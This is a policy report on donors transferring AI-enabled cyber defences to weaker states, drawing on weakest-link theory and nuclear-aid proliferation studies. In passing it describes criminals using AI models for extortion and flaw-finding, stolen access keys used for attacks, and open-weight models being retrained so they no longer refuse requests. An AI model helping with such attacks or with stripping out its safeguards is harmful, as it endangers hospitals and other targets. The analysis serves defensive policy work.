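# Defensive capacity transfer as a tool for managing AI-enabled threats

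## What defensive capacity transfer means and why AI raises it now

Defensive capacity transfer means giving another state tools, access, knowledge or money to help it protect itself. The donor can be a government, a company or an international body. Donors act partly out of self-interest, since a state that cannot secure its networks or nuclear material, or detect a new disease, endangers people beyond its borders. They have made such transfers for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes the transfers harder to judge, because a model that can help a hospital find weaknesses in its software can also help a criminal find them and extort the hospital.

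OpenEMR is a free medical records system used by more than 100,000 providers, including clinics in under-resourced settings. In April, the security company AISLE (2026) announced that its AI analyser had found 38 flaws in the program. AISLE's text rates two of them as critical, though its headline applies the word to all 38. The two worst flaws would have let anyone with a login copy the patient database, steal passwords and run their own code, according to SecurityWeek's *38 Vulnerabilities Found in OpenEMR Medical Software*. OpenEMR's maintainers have since fixed everything AISLE disclosed.

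An extortionist who ran the same analysis first would have got the same list. No public report shows attackers using OpenEMR's flaws, but criminals have used AI against other targets. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned a mass attack through an unknown flaw in a popular open-source administration tool. Google's analysts had high confidence that an AI model had helped to find the flaw, and they warned the vendor, possibly in time to prevent the attack. Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime* reported that in 2025 another criminal used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to extort at least 17 organisations, some of them in health care.

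### What counts as a transfer

General development aid overlaps with defensive transfer but is judged by a different standard. Most donor governments follow the accounting rules of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which require official aid to have the economic development and welfare of poorer countries as its main objective. A clinic meets that objective if its patients get better, but a disease laboratory funded as a defensive transfer also has to catch outbreaks that would otherwise have reached people elsewhere.

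Arms transfers, even of air-defence missiles, protect the recipient by letting it destroy or threaten an opponent's forces. Defensive capacity transfers instead remove a weakness, for example by providing a better lock for a uranium store or correcting a line of code. The distinction is less clear for software, because the usual way to check a network's defences is to attack it with the owner's permission, which requires attack tools.

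Proposals to share AI's economic benefits are based on fairness, which gives the poorest the strongest claim. A defensive transfer instead goes where an unprotected system would do the most harm to others, which might well be a middle-income country with a busy port. Diplomats already mix the two ideas. A 2026 United Nations listing describes a roundtable that France and the Paris Peace Forum convened to advance "a fair benefit-sharing of AI in cybersecurity".

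Here, a "weaker state" is one whose institutions cannot yet prevent, detect or repair the harm in question without help, so a rich country can be a weaker state with respect to a particular harm.

AI developers have a related idea called differential access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) defines it as shaping access to models with advanced cyber abilities so that defenders gain the advantage. The scheme ranks organisations, not countries, by how much depends on them and how safely and competently they could use the model. Apple and Microsoft rank near the top, and neither needs foreign assistance. Differential access becomes defensive capacity transfer only when the defender receiving access belongs to a weaker state.

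### Why finding a flaw and exploiting it take the same skill

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and a patch is the change that removes it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so called because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

The flaw that Google's analysts caught shows how much of the work attackers and defenders share. The administration tool asked users for a second proof of identity after their password, but a developer had written in an exception that let an attacker with a valid password skip the second check. Conventional scanners look for crashes and badly handled input, and this code had neither problem. To find the flaw, a person or a model had to read the program, work out what the developer intended, and notice the line that contradicted it. A defender would take the same steps, and would then probably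 build a working demonstration to prove that the flaw was real. The two jobs differ only after that. The defender has to correct the code without breaking anything else and get the correction onto every machine, while the attacker needs one machine that still runs the old version.

Dual-use capabilities can be used for both protection and attack. *Asymmetry by Design* pairs each offensive skill with a defensive one, such as writing malware with writing security tools, or hiding in a network with detecting an intruder. The overlap is wide but uneven. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers and defenders almost equally, while an alarm tuned to one hospital's network traffic is of little use to an attacker.

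Even a patch reveals the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists racing to exploit newly patched flaws as a habit of opportunistic criminals. A patch can therefore leave those who are slow to install it worse off than before, and a weaker state is likely to have many of them.

### The forms a transfer can take

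A donor can hand over a capability outright, lend it, or keep it and send only the results. The table lists these forms roughly in order of how hard they are to withdraw, starting with the hardest.

| Form | What the recipient can do with it | What the donor can still see or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable tools and model weights | Run, copy and alter them on its own machines | Almost nothing; copies stay out for good |
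| Equipment | Use it while power, parts and staff last | Inspections, if the agreement allows them; spare parts and updates |
| Training | Apply the skill to any problem and teach others | Who attends; nothing afterwards |
| Money | Hire, buy and maintain what it thinks it needs | Audited accounts; the next instalment |
| Managed access to a model | Put its own tasks to a model on the developer's servers | The requests themselves; the developer can narrow or close the account |
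| A service that the donor runs | Ask for a test of its systems and read the findings | Everything the tool does, up to the handover of the findings |
| Finished warnings and patches | Act on the warning or install the fix | Only whether to send the next one |

The order is debatable. Training arguably belongs at the top because a donor cannot take it back. A donor cannot take back a warning either, but a warning about one flaw doesn't give the recipient a general ability to find others.

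Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases irreversible, because copies survive even if hosting sites take the model down, and the developer cannot force a correction on people who already have it. Users can also retrain the model so that it no longer refuses requests. The same permanence is attractive to a weaker state, because no foreign government can switch the model off. The state can also keep sensitive data at home and adapt the model to a minority language.

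Managed access means that vetted users reach a model through its developer's servers, where their use can be monitored and their access withdrawn. It gives the donor far more control, though not complete control. Anthropic found that one extortion crew had stolen AI access keys from its victims and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. This is an example of diversion, which means the use of transferred capacity by a person or for a purpose that the donor did not agree to. Monitoring makes it possible to stop diversion, but three weeks is a long time when the same crew, in one intrusion, went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

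Withdrawal can also affect people it was not aimed at. In June 2026 the United States required Anthropic to obtain licences before any foreigner could use its two most advanced models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everybody. Government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The models came back on 1 July, but a recipient whose defences depended on them would have had to do without them for those weeks.

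A donor can avoid handing over the model by running the service itself. *Asymmetry by Design* sketches a version in which the owner of a very capable system, perhaps a government, tests other organisations' networks by imitating a state attacker and tells them what it found. The findings must still be kept secure, because a list of unrepaired flaws is worth stealing. RUSI, a British defence institute, notes that code exploiting an unknown browser flaw can cost from a few hundred thousand to several million dollars.

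How much a transfer helps depends on the recipient's absorptive capacity, which is its ability to use what it receives and keep it working. Many operators of power grids and other vital services are what *Asymmetry by Design* calls low-maturity critical actors, meaning that a great deal depends on them but they have few people who could use an advanced tool. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, which focuses on the United States, calls for standards and systems to help such operators turn access to a model into actual defence. Woodward and Rogoyski add that AI already finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them, and that the AI-run attacks observed so far got in through unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. A hospital with nobody to install updates gains little from a model that finds more flaws, and may benefit more from a patch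 and a technician to install it.

### Why one state's weakness reaches others, and what AI changes

Countries run the same software, so one attack can spread across many of them. In 2017 a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, disrupted hospitals across England and hit more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide (Chatham House, *In the face of growing AI cyber threats*, 2026). It cost the National Health Service £5.9 million in lost hospital activity, according to He et al. (2023). Microsoft had issued a patch two months before the attack, but the worm spread through machines whose owners had not installed it. Weak defences in one country can also endanger others outside computing. An infection that no laboratory identifies can spread abroad through air travel, and a thief can carry nuclear material from a badly guarded store to another continent.

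*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) extends the point to AI, arguing that states with little technical capacity may inadvertently become sources of failures and misuse that spread internationally. The paper does not measure this effect, and the harm from a breach does not always cross borders. In one case from Anthropic's misuse report, suspected Russian spies took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority, and the loss presumably fell mostly on that country's own citizens. How far one member's weakness determines the risk for a whole group is a question for formal models.

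AI has changed the cost and speed of cyberattacks. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, estimates that a complete AI-run attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026, and as little as $50 to $100 on the cheapest models. These are costs per attempt, and the cheapest models presumably fail more often. According to figures cited in IAPP's *AI such as Mythos Preview raises the urgency of cross-border flows*, the average time between the discovery of a flaw and its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23.2 days in 2025, and a working attack now appears about 20 hours after discovery. The 20-hour figure measures when an attack appears, not when its use is confirmed, so comparing it with the 23.2 days may overstate the drop.

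Cheap attacks strengthen the case for helping weak defenders. They also weaken the objection that a transfer could do harm, because that harm depends on counterfactual availability, the extent to which attackers would have the same capability anyway. Woodward and Rogoyski report a British and American government test from July 2026 in which Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, broke all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, succeeded six or seven times. Withholding the best models therefore still denied attackers some capability at that date, though less than a donor might have hoped, and open-weight models have improved since.

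### The precedents and the questions

Older fields offer a longer record of capacity transfer. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the United States paid to guard, count and destroy nuclear weapons and material in its successor states, to keep them from being stolen or sold. Civilian nuclear aid, which has spread reactors and training since the 1950s, raises the opposite worry that aid could help a country build weapons, because learning to run a reactor teaches part of what a weapons programme needs.

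In cybersecurity, richer governments have helped others set up national emergency response teams, and have sent specialists, equipment and money after serious attacks. A government can also use the same skills and monitoring tools to watch its critics.

To guard against pandemics, donors fund laboratories, disease surveillance and field epidemiologists abroad so that health workers detect an outbreak before it reaches other countries. The main difficulty is measuring how well this works, because an outbreak stopped early looks much like one that was never going to spread.

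Defensive capacity transfer has no comparable record in AI. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gives selected defenders a strong flaw-finding model, began only in April 2026, and the company moved its members into a wider scheme with three levels of access in October. Much of what the public knows about results comes from companies describing their own products, as AISLE did. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reviewed efforts to make societies more resilient to AI and found little concrete evidence on whether most of them work. Much of the argument therefore rests on the older fields, which are an imperfect comparison because files, unlike plutonium, are easy to copy.

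Judging a defensive capacity transfer requires evidence on four questions. The first is whether the recipient suffers fewer or milder attacks, thefts or outbreaks, since training more people or finding more flaws does not by itself show that it is safer. The second is whether other states also become safer or attackers just shift to neighbouring states. The third is whether the capability leaks and, if so, whether it gives attackers anything they lacked. The fourth is whether the gain lasts after the donor's money and staff have left.

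## Theory: when protecting a weak state lowers risk for everyone

Some shared benefits are only as good as the smallest contribution to them. Economists had usually assumed that the level of a public good, a benefit that nobody in a group can be excluded from, was the sum of the members' contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level of the benefit for the whole group, and under the best-shot rule, the largest does.

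His example was a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a stretch of dyke. Suppose three countries share the island, with dykes 4, 3 and 1 metres high. A surge of 2 metres floods all of them, because the water comes in through the third country. The first country gains nothing by adding a metre to its own dyke, but if it pays for 2 more metres on the third country's, all three are safe from surges of up to 3 metres. Another metre there would add no protection unless the second country also built higher.

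A rich country in this position has a selfish reason to pay for a poor one's defences, and a reason to stop once the poor country is no longer the weakest member. Under the best-shot rule, the rich country would do better to spend the money on the strongest member.

Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, identifies a flaw in the weakest-link argument. An islander can protect himself from his neighbour's neglect by building a dyke all the way round his own land, including along the inland border. On a square island split between two owners, he builds three sides instead of two. Cooperation would still save the cost of the inner wall, but it is not the only way to stay dry. A country that can screen arrivals or cut a network connection is in a similar position. It depends on its neighbour only to the extent that these barriers leak or cost more than helping the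 neighbour would.

### Money or help in kind

*Weakest-link public goods* (Vicary and Sandler, 2002) asks whether the rich member should send money or provide the protection itself. According to *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007), it found that money may leave both sides better off if the two countries are equally efficient at producing protection. That condition matters for software because a company should probably send a patch, rather than money, if it can write one far more cheaply than a foreign ministry can.

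The recipient's wealth also affects whether the form of aid matters. Lei and colleagues model two equally efficient countries, one richer than the other. When the recipient is moderately poor, the form of aid can make no difference, because the recipient cuts its own spending on protection by whatever the donor supplies. A very poor recipient spends too little on protection to make that cut.

For example, a rich country might have an income of 108 and a poor one 12, with each willing to spend up to a third of its income on protection. Without aid, the poor country spends 4, so both are protected to level 4. In the model, the rich country's best gift of money is 18. The poor country then has 30 and spends 10 of it on protection, so both reach level 10. The best gift in kind is also 18, but all of it becomes protection, so both reach level 18 once the rich country spends the same amount on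 its own protection. The donor prefers to give in kind, but the recipient prefers money, which leaves it 20 for everything else instead of 12.

Lei and colleagues also ran the game with students at a New Zealand university. The students played in pairs for 30 rounds, with 10 tokens initially split between them either 6.25 to 3.75 or 8.25 to 1.75. The researchers chose payoffs for which the theory predicted no difference between money and help in kind, but money produced more protection when the wealth gap was small, and help in kind produced more when it was large. When rich players could choose, they preferred to give in kind even when it did not serve them best. These results are limited evidence about governments, because the players were students dividing tokens and, unlike real donors, could not attach conditions to their gifts.

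### How one member's neglect affects the others

The dyke example leaves out how members respond to each other. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, studied this with two airlines deciding whether to screen the bags they check in. Screening costs 185. An airline that does not screen has a 20% chance of loading a bomb onto its own plane, with a loss of 1,000, and a 10% chance of passing one to the other airline, which does not recheck transferred bags. (The probabilities are far higher than real ones, to keep the sums simple.)

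If the other airline screens, screening costs 185 and doing nothing costs 200 on average, so screening is cheaper. If the other airline does not screen, screening still costs 185 and leaves an expected loss of 100 from transferred bags, for a total of 285, compared with 280 for doing nothing. So either both airlines screen or neither does, and if neither does, each is 95 worse off than if both had screened.

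A small subsidy can lead both airlines to screen. Paying one airline slightly more than 5 makes screening worthwhile for it. The other then screens at its own expense, and after that the first has reason to continue without the subsidy. Foreign aid that worked this way would have lasting effects even if the donor left. If screening cost 230, however, neither airline would pay for it whatever the other did, although both would be better off if both screened. The subsidy would then have to be larger and permanent.

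When there are many members, a donor has to choose whom to help first. Heal and Kunreuther showed in a later general model, also titled *Interdependent Security*, that the smallest group whose protection tips everyone else into protecting themselves is also the cheapest such group. That group need not consist of the poorest members.

Computer networks make the problem worse because a virus can spread from one machine to all the others, whereas a bomb explodes only once. If we put the airline numbers into Kunreuther and Heal's formula for networks, protecting a machine is worth 200 to its owner when all the others are protected, about 77 when nine others are unprotected, and about 1 when forty-nine are. A ministry on a badly kept national network may therefore be rational to neglect its own machines, and a donor that secures only that ministry will achieve little.

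Vaccination has the opposite effect on incentives. The more people around you are vaccinated, the less you need the vaccine, so helping one country can weaken its neighbour's motive to protect itself. A burglar alarm sign directly raises the neighbours' risk. If a burglar picks one of ten identical houses at random and one owner puts up a sign, the risk to each of the others rises from one in ten to one in nine. Hidden protection avoids this because the burglar cannot tell which houses to skip. A donor worried about pushing attackers towards a recipient's neighbours might therefore keep quiet about whom it has helped.

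### Which AI-enabled threats fit these models

Infectious disease comes closest to the weakest-link rule. An AI model that helped a novice make a pathogen would raise the chance of an outbreak in places that could not detect it. Sandler (2023), in *COVID-19 Activities*, argues that the countries with the lowest vaccination rates or the least isolation had a disproportionate influence on the spread of new strains. This claim is weaker than the strict rule, under which only the worst performer would count, and good hospitals at home still save lives when surveillance abroad fails. Countries also do not reliably help each other, even when they would benefit from doing so. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, treat pandemic control as a weakest-link game and point out that experiments do not support the assumption that players coordinate easily.

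The weakest-link rule fits self-copying malware imperfectly. An owner who had installed Microsoft's patch before the 2017 worm struck had a defence that didn't depend on what others did, the equivalent of Brooks's inner wall. The rule applies more closely to networks whose members trust one another, because an intruder who gets into one office can use its connections to reach the rest.

The theory mostly does not apply to extortion of a single hospital, fraud or the theft of identity records. Much of the harm is local, and criminals blocked from one target may try another. There are good reasons to help such a hospital, but they concern its patients more than the safety of other countries.

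Finding flaws in widely used software follows the best-shot rule. One capable finder is enough for everybody, as AISLE was for OpenEMR, provided the maintainers fix what it reports. Each owner must then install the fix. The theory therefore supports giving the strongest flaw-finding tools to whoever can use them best, wherever they are, and helping weaker states with installation.

### When attackers and defenders both improve

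A transferred tool that leaks improves both sides at once. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled what happens then. A program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D, and the attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. The expected number of usable flaws is

A × (N − D) / N

If attackers and defenders improve equally at finding flaws, the improvement helps attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose there are ten flaws. If each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws, meaning flaws the defender has not found. That number rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten.

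Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a weak point stops attacks there.
- With enough investment the defender can fully cover every weak point.
- At some lower level of investment, gaps remain that the attacker can exploit.
- The attack as a whole achieves something if it succeeds at any point, and nothing if it fails at all of them.

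Missile defence probably does not meet the second condition. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a ship cannot surround itself with them so densely that there are no gaps, because they would get in each other's way. Adding missiles on both sides therefore continues to favour the attacker.

Weak states may not meet the first condition for software. The model counts a flaw as closed once the defender finds it, but the defender still has to get it repaired. If only half of the flaws it finds are repaired, the later shift in the defender's favour does not happen. The number of flaws the attacker can use rises to five out of ten and stays there, however good both sides become at finding them.

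A leak can also exactly cancel the benefit of a transfer. If the attacker finds five flaws and the defender finds two, the attacker can use four. A transfer that helps the defender find five cuts the usable flaws to 2.5. If the tool then leaks and the attacker finds eight, four are usable again.

The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides used similar tools, they would tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore left open the short-run effect of automated flaw-finding. They expected defenders to win in the long run if their tools could find most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

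### Using the time before a capability spreads

Attackers may get a capability without any leak, because the cost of matching any fixed level of AI ability falls quickly, even as the cost of training the best model keeps rising. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, writes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years. She compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

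Toner was answering a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from malicious actors by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. She does not reject these measures, but she thinks they can only delay the spread of a given capability. She calls the delay an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to build defences. Her examples include training the operators of vital infrastructure, building the newest models' abilities into ordinary security software, and expanding disease surveillance. Short restrictions can lengthen the buffer. Testing early for capabilities that models are about to gain can also lengthen it, because defensive work can then start sooner.

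She concedes that the buffer may be too short. A new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, or operators could be very slow to change. Slow operators are a greater worry in weaker states, which have the same buffer as everyone else but need longer to train staff and replace old systems. Part of the buffer has also been used up already, as Kimi K3's one success in the July 2026 government test showed.

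### A test for a single transfer

A donor can combine these considerations in one inequality. A transfer lowers global risk if

aB > qH(1 − c)

The left side is the harm that the transfer prevents. B is the harm avoided if the recipient acts on every finding, and a is the share of findings it acts on. The right side is the harm that the transfer may cause, where q is the chance of diversion, H is the harm that diversion could add, and c is counterfactual availability. If c is 0, attackers have no other way to get the capability, and if c is 1, they would have it anyway, so a leak adds no harm.

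The numbers in the table are illustrative, in arbitrary units of harm. B is 60 and H is 2,000 throughout.

| Transfer | a | q | c | Harm prevented | Expected harm added | Lowers risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable tool | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 30 | 50 | No |
| Monitored service | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 30 | 5 | Yes |
| Downloadable tool, when attackers have close substitutes | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 30 | 10 | Yes |
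| The same, for a recipient that repairs little | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 6 | 10 | No |

The downloadable tool fails at first because a 5% chance of a very large harm outweighs a moderate benefit. It passes with monitoring, which cuts that chance to 0.5%. It also passes without monitoring once attackers can get most of the same capability elsewhere, but only if the recipient acts on more than one in six findings, so it still fails for a recipient that acts on one in ten.

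Waiting for c to rise is a poor strategy, although it makes any transfer look safer. Attackers who have close substitutes are already using them, and the recipient stays unprotected in the meantime. Toner's argument supports acting while c is still low. A leak would also do the most damage then, so early help should come in forms that keep q small, such as a service or a finished patch.

The number of recipients also matters. Benefits can add up across recipients, but a leaked file cannot be recalled, so a second leak does little further harm. Suppose a donor gives the downloadable tool from the first row to fifty states, each with an independent 5% chance of diversion. The benefits total 1,500. The chance of at least one leak is about 92%, which puts the expected harm at about 920. The benefits therefore exceed the expected harm for fifty states, although they do not for one. This holds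 only if the fifty benefits are separate. States that run the same software would find many of the same flaws, and one good finder could have served them all.

The inequality leaves out several things:

- **Cost.** A transfer can pass and still do less good than the same money spent on a technician.
- **Shifted attacks.** If criminals move on to a neighbour, B overstates the gain.
- **Dependence.** A recipient that builds its defences on a foreign model can lose them overnight, as in June 2026.
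- **Riskier behaviour.** A state that feels safer may take more risks.
- **Who bears the harm.** A government that turns a monitoring tool on its critics harms its own citizens, while some of the benefit goes to people in the donor country. Adding the two together hides this.

### Deciding who gets access

*Asymmetry by Design*, the 2025 proposal for differential access, addresses the same trade-off qualitatively. It offers developers three approaches. "Promote access" is for lower-risk capabilities, which the developer releases openly or promotes to defenders through early access and subsidies. "Manage access" is for medium-risk capabilities, where the developer checks who users are and limits what each can do. "Deny by default" is for capabilities that would give an attacker something like the power of a state. Only a few vetted defenders get access to those, and in the extreme case only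 the developer and governments do.

The choice among the approaches depends mostly on the right-hand side of the inequality. Promoting access makes sense when H is small or c is large, and the proposal recommends considering it where open models already match the capability. Managing access lowers q. Denial suits cases where H is so large that even a small q is too much. But denial creates what *Asymmetry by Design* calls an "offensive overhang", in which attackers adopt similar capabilities while defenders go without.

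The proposal's ranking of defenders fits the inequality too. A defender's importance to others corresponds roughly to B, while its skill and care raise a and lower q. Keystone defenders, such as major software suppliers, are important, skilled and careful. Lower-criticality force multipliers, such as independent security researchers, do work that protects others. Low-maturity critical actors, such as the operator of a regional power grid with two IT staff, have a large B, a small a and probably a high q.

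As a rule, the more capable the model, the more mature a defender must be to get it. Applied across countries, this rule would send the best tools to the states that need them least and leave the weakest defences as they were. *Asymmetry by Design* offers partial answers: a developer can test low-maturity actors' networks for them, supply them through security companies that already serve them, or give them weaker tools derived from the model. All of these lower q, but none has much effect on a.

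*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers for the release of open-weight models, with openness depending on assessed risk and demonstrated safety. Release decisions affect what is available to everyone, so they affect c for all donors at once. The paper also finds that developers share no common standard for these releases, so a donor cannot predict c very far ahead.

### Whether anyone can fill in the numbers

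The inequality depends on q, H and c, which nobody can estimate well. Successful diversion is usually secret, H depends on attacks that have mostly never happened, and c changes with every new open model. The result is also very sensitive to these guesses, so a donor can choose an H that supports a decision it has already made. If H is 200 instead of 2,000, the downloadable tool in the first row passes easily, with an expected harm of 5. If H is 20,000, even the monitored service fails, with an expected harm of 50 against 30.

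This is a good reason not to use the inequality to approve or reject a transfer on its own. It works better for comparing two forms of the same transfer, because H and c are then similar for both and largely cancel out. If the monitored service's q is a tenth of the tool's, its expected harm is also a tenth of the tool's, whatever H is.

A donor can also calculate how large H would have to be for the transfer to fail. With the other numbers from the first two rows, H would have to be 1,200 for the downloadable tool and 12,000 for the service. People who cannot agree on a value for H may still agree that it is below 12,000.

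The share of findings that a recipient acts on is much easier to learn than H. Researchers can measure it directly by reporting real flaws to the owners of vulnerable systems and counting how many they fix.

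## Statistical studies: did peaceful nuclear aid spread weapons programmes?

The chance of diversion is harder to measure than the share of findings a recipient acts on, but there is a long record of diversion in civil nuclear aid. Some countries that received reactors and training later started weapons programmes, and several researchers have tried to find out whether the aid made that more likely.

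Most of this aid grew out of Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations in 1953. Countries without nuclear technology would get help with its peaceful uses, and in return they would accept limits on military use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, would inspect their facilities. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned this bargain into a general rule. But peaceful and military uses share much of their equipment. A power reactor produces plutonium as a by-product, and a reprocessing plant can extract it for new fuel or for a bomb. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb-grade uranium by enriching it further.

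### Agreements, training and research reactors

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, assembled more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civil nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to end up with a bomb, especially if they faced a security threat. The usual explanation is that a weapons programme costs less for a government that already employs nuclear engineers, so it needs less provocation to start one than a government that would have to train them first.

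Fuhrmann extended this conclusion beyond enrichment and reprocessing, arguing that even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raises the likelihood of a weapons programme. He used India and Pakistan as case studies. In his view, "proliferation-proof" nuclear assistance does not exist. If he is right, a donor cannot make a transfer safe just by leaving out the most dangerous equipment.

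However, a signed agreement is only a rough measure of what a country received. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) reports that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. Some of them may still have gained training or a research reactor. For others, the agreement may show little more than the government's interest in nuclear technology, an interest that could also lead to a weapons programme.

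Aid from an international body may carry the same risk as aid from a single country. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examined the IAEA's aid programme, called technical cooperation. They found more weapons activity among states that received IAEA help with the fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and reprocessing, so Miller counts their work among the studies linking aid to proliferation. The IAEA also inspects the states it helps, so this result suggests that inspection by the donor does not remove the danger. The result is still a correlation, and it could arise because governments that want a bomb have good reason to ask for this help.

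### Help with the most dangerous steps

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied a much narrower class of transfers. He counted aid as sensitive if it helped a state design or build a weapon, supplied a significant amount of bomb-grade material, or helped build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Twelve states received such aid between 1945 and 2000. Three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) acquired nuclear weapons in that period, and so did six states that had received no such aid.

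Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates how a factor changes the yearly risk of an event that has not yet happened. His main model covered 156 countries and controlled for income, industrial capacity, rivalries, alliances with nuclear powers, type of government and trade. Sensitive aid raised the risk of acquiring the bomb by 711%, to about eight times the risk without aid. Among the 18 countries that already had weapons programmes, it raised the risk by 338%. When Kroenig compared recipients only with similar non-recipients, the recipients' risk was roughly thirteen times as high.

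These multiples apply to a low base rate. Nine acquisitions in about 5,900 country-years (one country observed for one year) is an average risk of about 0.15% a year. Eight times that is a little over 1% a year, which is alarming over two decades but still leaves acquisition far from certain. The estimate is also imprecise, since Kroenig's published standard error gives a 95% range of about 2 to 28 times for the main effect.

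The result depends heavily on a few countries. It remained statistically significant when Kroenig dropped China, Israel or Pakistan one at a time, but lost significance when he dropped any two of them. He points out that this is hardly surprising, since dropping two leaves only one successful recipient.

The case histories make the effect easier to believe. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. Israel assembled its first weapon in 1967. When China supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was running. Their presence mattered because enrichment centrifuges spin at about the speed of sound, and inexperienced engineers often crash them. Iraq,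 by contrast, tried several enrichment methods in the decade after 1981 and failed with most of them.

Egypt fits Kroenig's argument less well. He says the country failed to get the bomb because it could not find a substantial supplier, yet his own list of sensitive transfers includes French help to Egypt with reprocessing from 1980.

Recipients also became suppliers. The Soviet Union helped China between 1958 and 1960, China helped Pakistan in the 1980s, and Pakistan then supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. So even a donor that trusts its recipient may have to worry about whom the recipient will help decades later.

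But few of these were well-meant transfers that went wrong. France gave Israel a weapon design, and Moscow helped China partly to strengthen its ability to deter an American attack. Kroenig's main result shows that weapons assistance probably helps states build the bomb. His most relevant finding on peaceful aid is in a footnote. Countries that had ever received foreign help to build a research or power reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire the bomb. The relationship was negative in every model and statistically significant in some.

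That is hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's claim about research reactors, although Fuhrmann counted agreements of every kind and Kroenig's footnote concerns reactor construction. Kroenig suggested that the treaty's bargain might be working, with countries giving up the chance of weapons in exchange for civil technology. He was one of four scholars who responded to Fuhrmann in the journal that had published Fuhrmann's article. The exchange, which Fuhrmann co-authored, appeared as Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), in *Correspondence*.

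### Why power reactors may restrain their owners

Miller developed that idea into a full reply to the view that nuclear energy leads to nuclear weapons. He looked only at countries with a power reactor running or under construction, leaving out research reactors and agreements. Twenty-eight such countries never pursued a bomb. Ten pursued one while they had an energy programme, but the energy programme came first in only five. Only Argentina had a reactor running before its weapons programme began, and scholars dispute whether it ever meant to build a weapon.

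Miller then compared how often countries with and without reactors started weapons programmes between 1954 and 2000. The table gives his rates and the number of starts they imply.

| Status of the country in a given year | Country-years | Programmes started | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor running | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No reactor running | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Reactor running or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
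| No reactor running or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

The answer depends on what counts as a nuclear energy programme. Countries with a running reactor started weapons programmes slightly less often than others, but when reactors under construction are included, countries with reactors started them at two and a half times the rate of others. Miller argued that the second difference reflects wealth and industry, which make both reactors and bombs easier to build. Once he controlled for those, the odds of starting a weapons programme were 1.4 times as high for countries with an energy programme, but the difference was not statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. The estimated effect of energy programmes was negative in seven of his nine main models and statistically significant in none.

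This is weaker evidence of safety than it may appear, because the comparison rests on four programme starts. One of the four was Iran's, and Iran had suspended work on its reactor at the time. A rough calculation from the counts in the table, without controls, gives a 95% range from a 20% reduction in risk to an eightfold increase. Miller acknowledges that his tests have little power to detect an effect, but argues that a strong effect should have produced large positive estimates, even if uncertain, and most of his were small and negative.

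He also asked whether an energy programme helps a country finish a bomb once it has decided to build one. Four of nine countries with energy programmes succeeded, compared with three of eight without. Those figures include North Korea among the countries without a programme. If it is moved to the other group, the comparison becomes five of ten against two of seven, which looks much more like an advantage.

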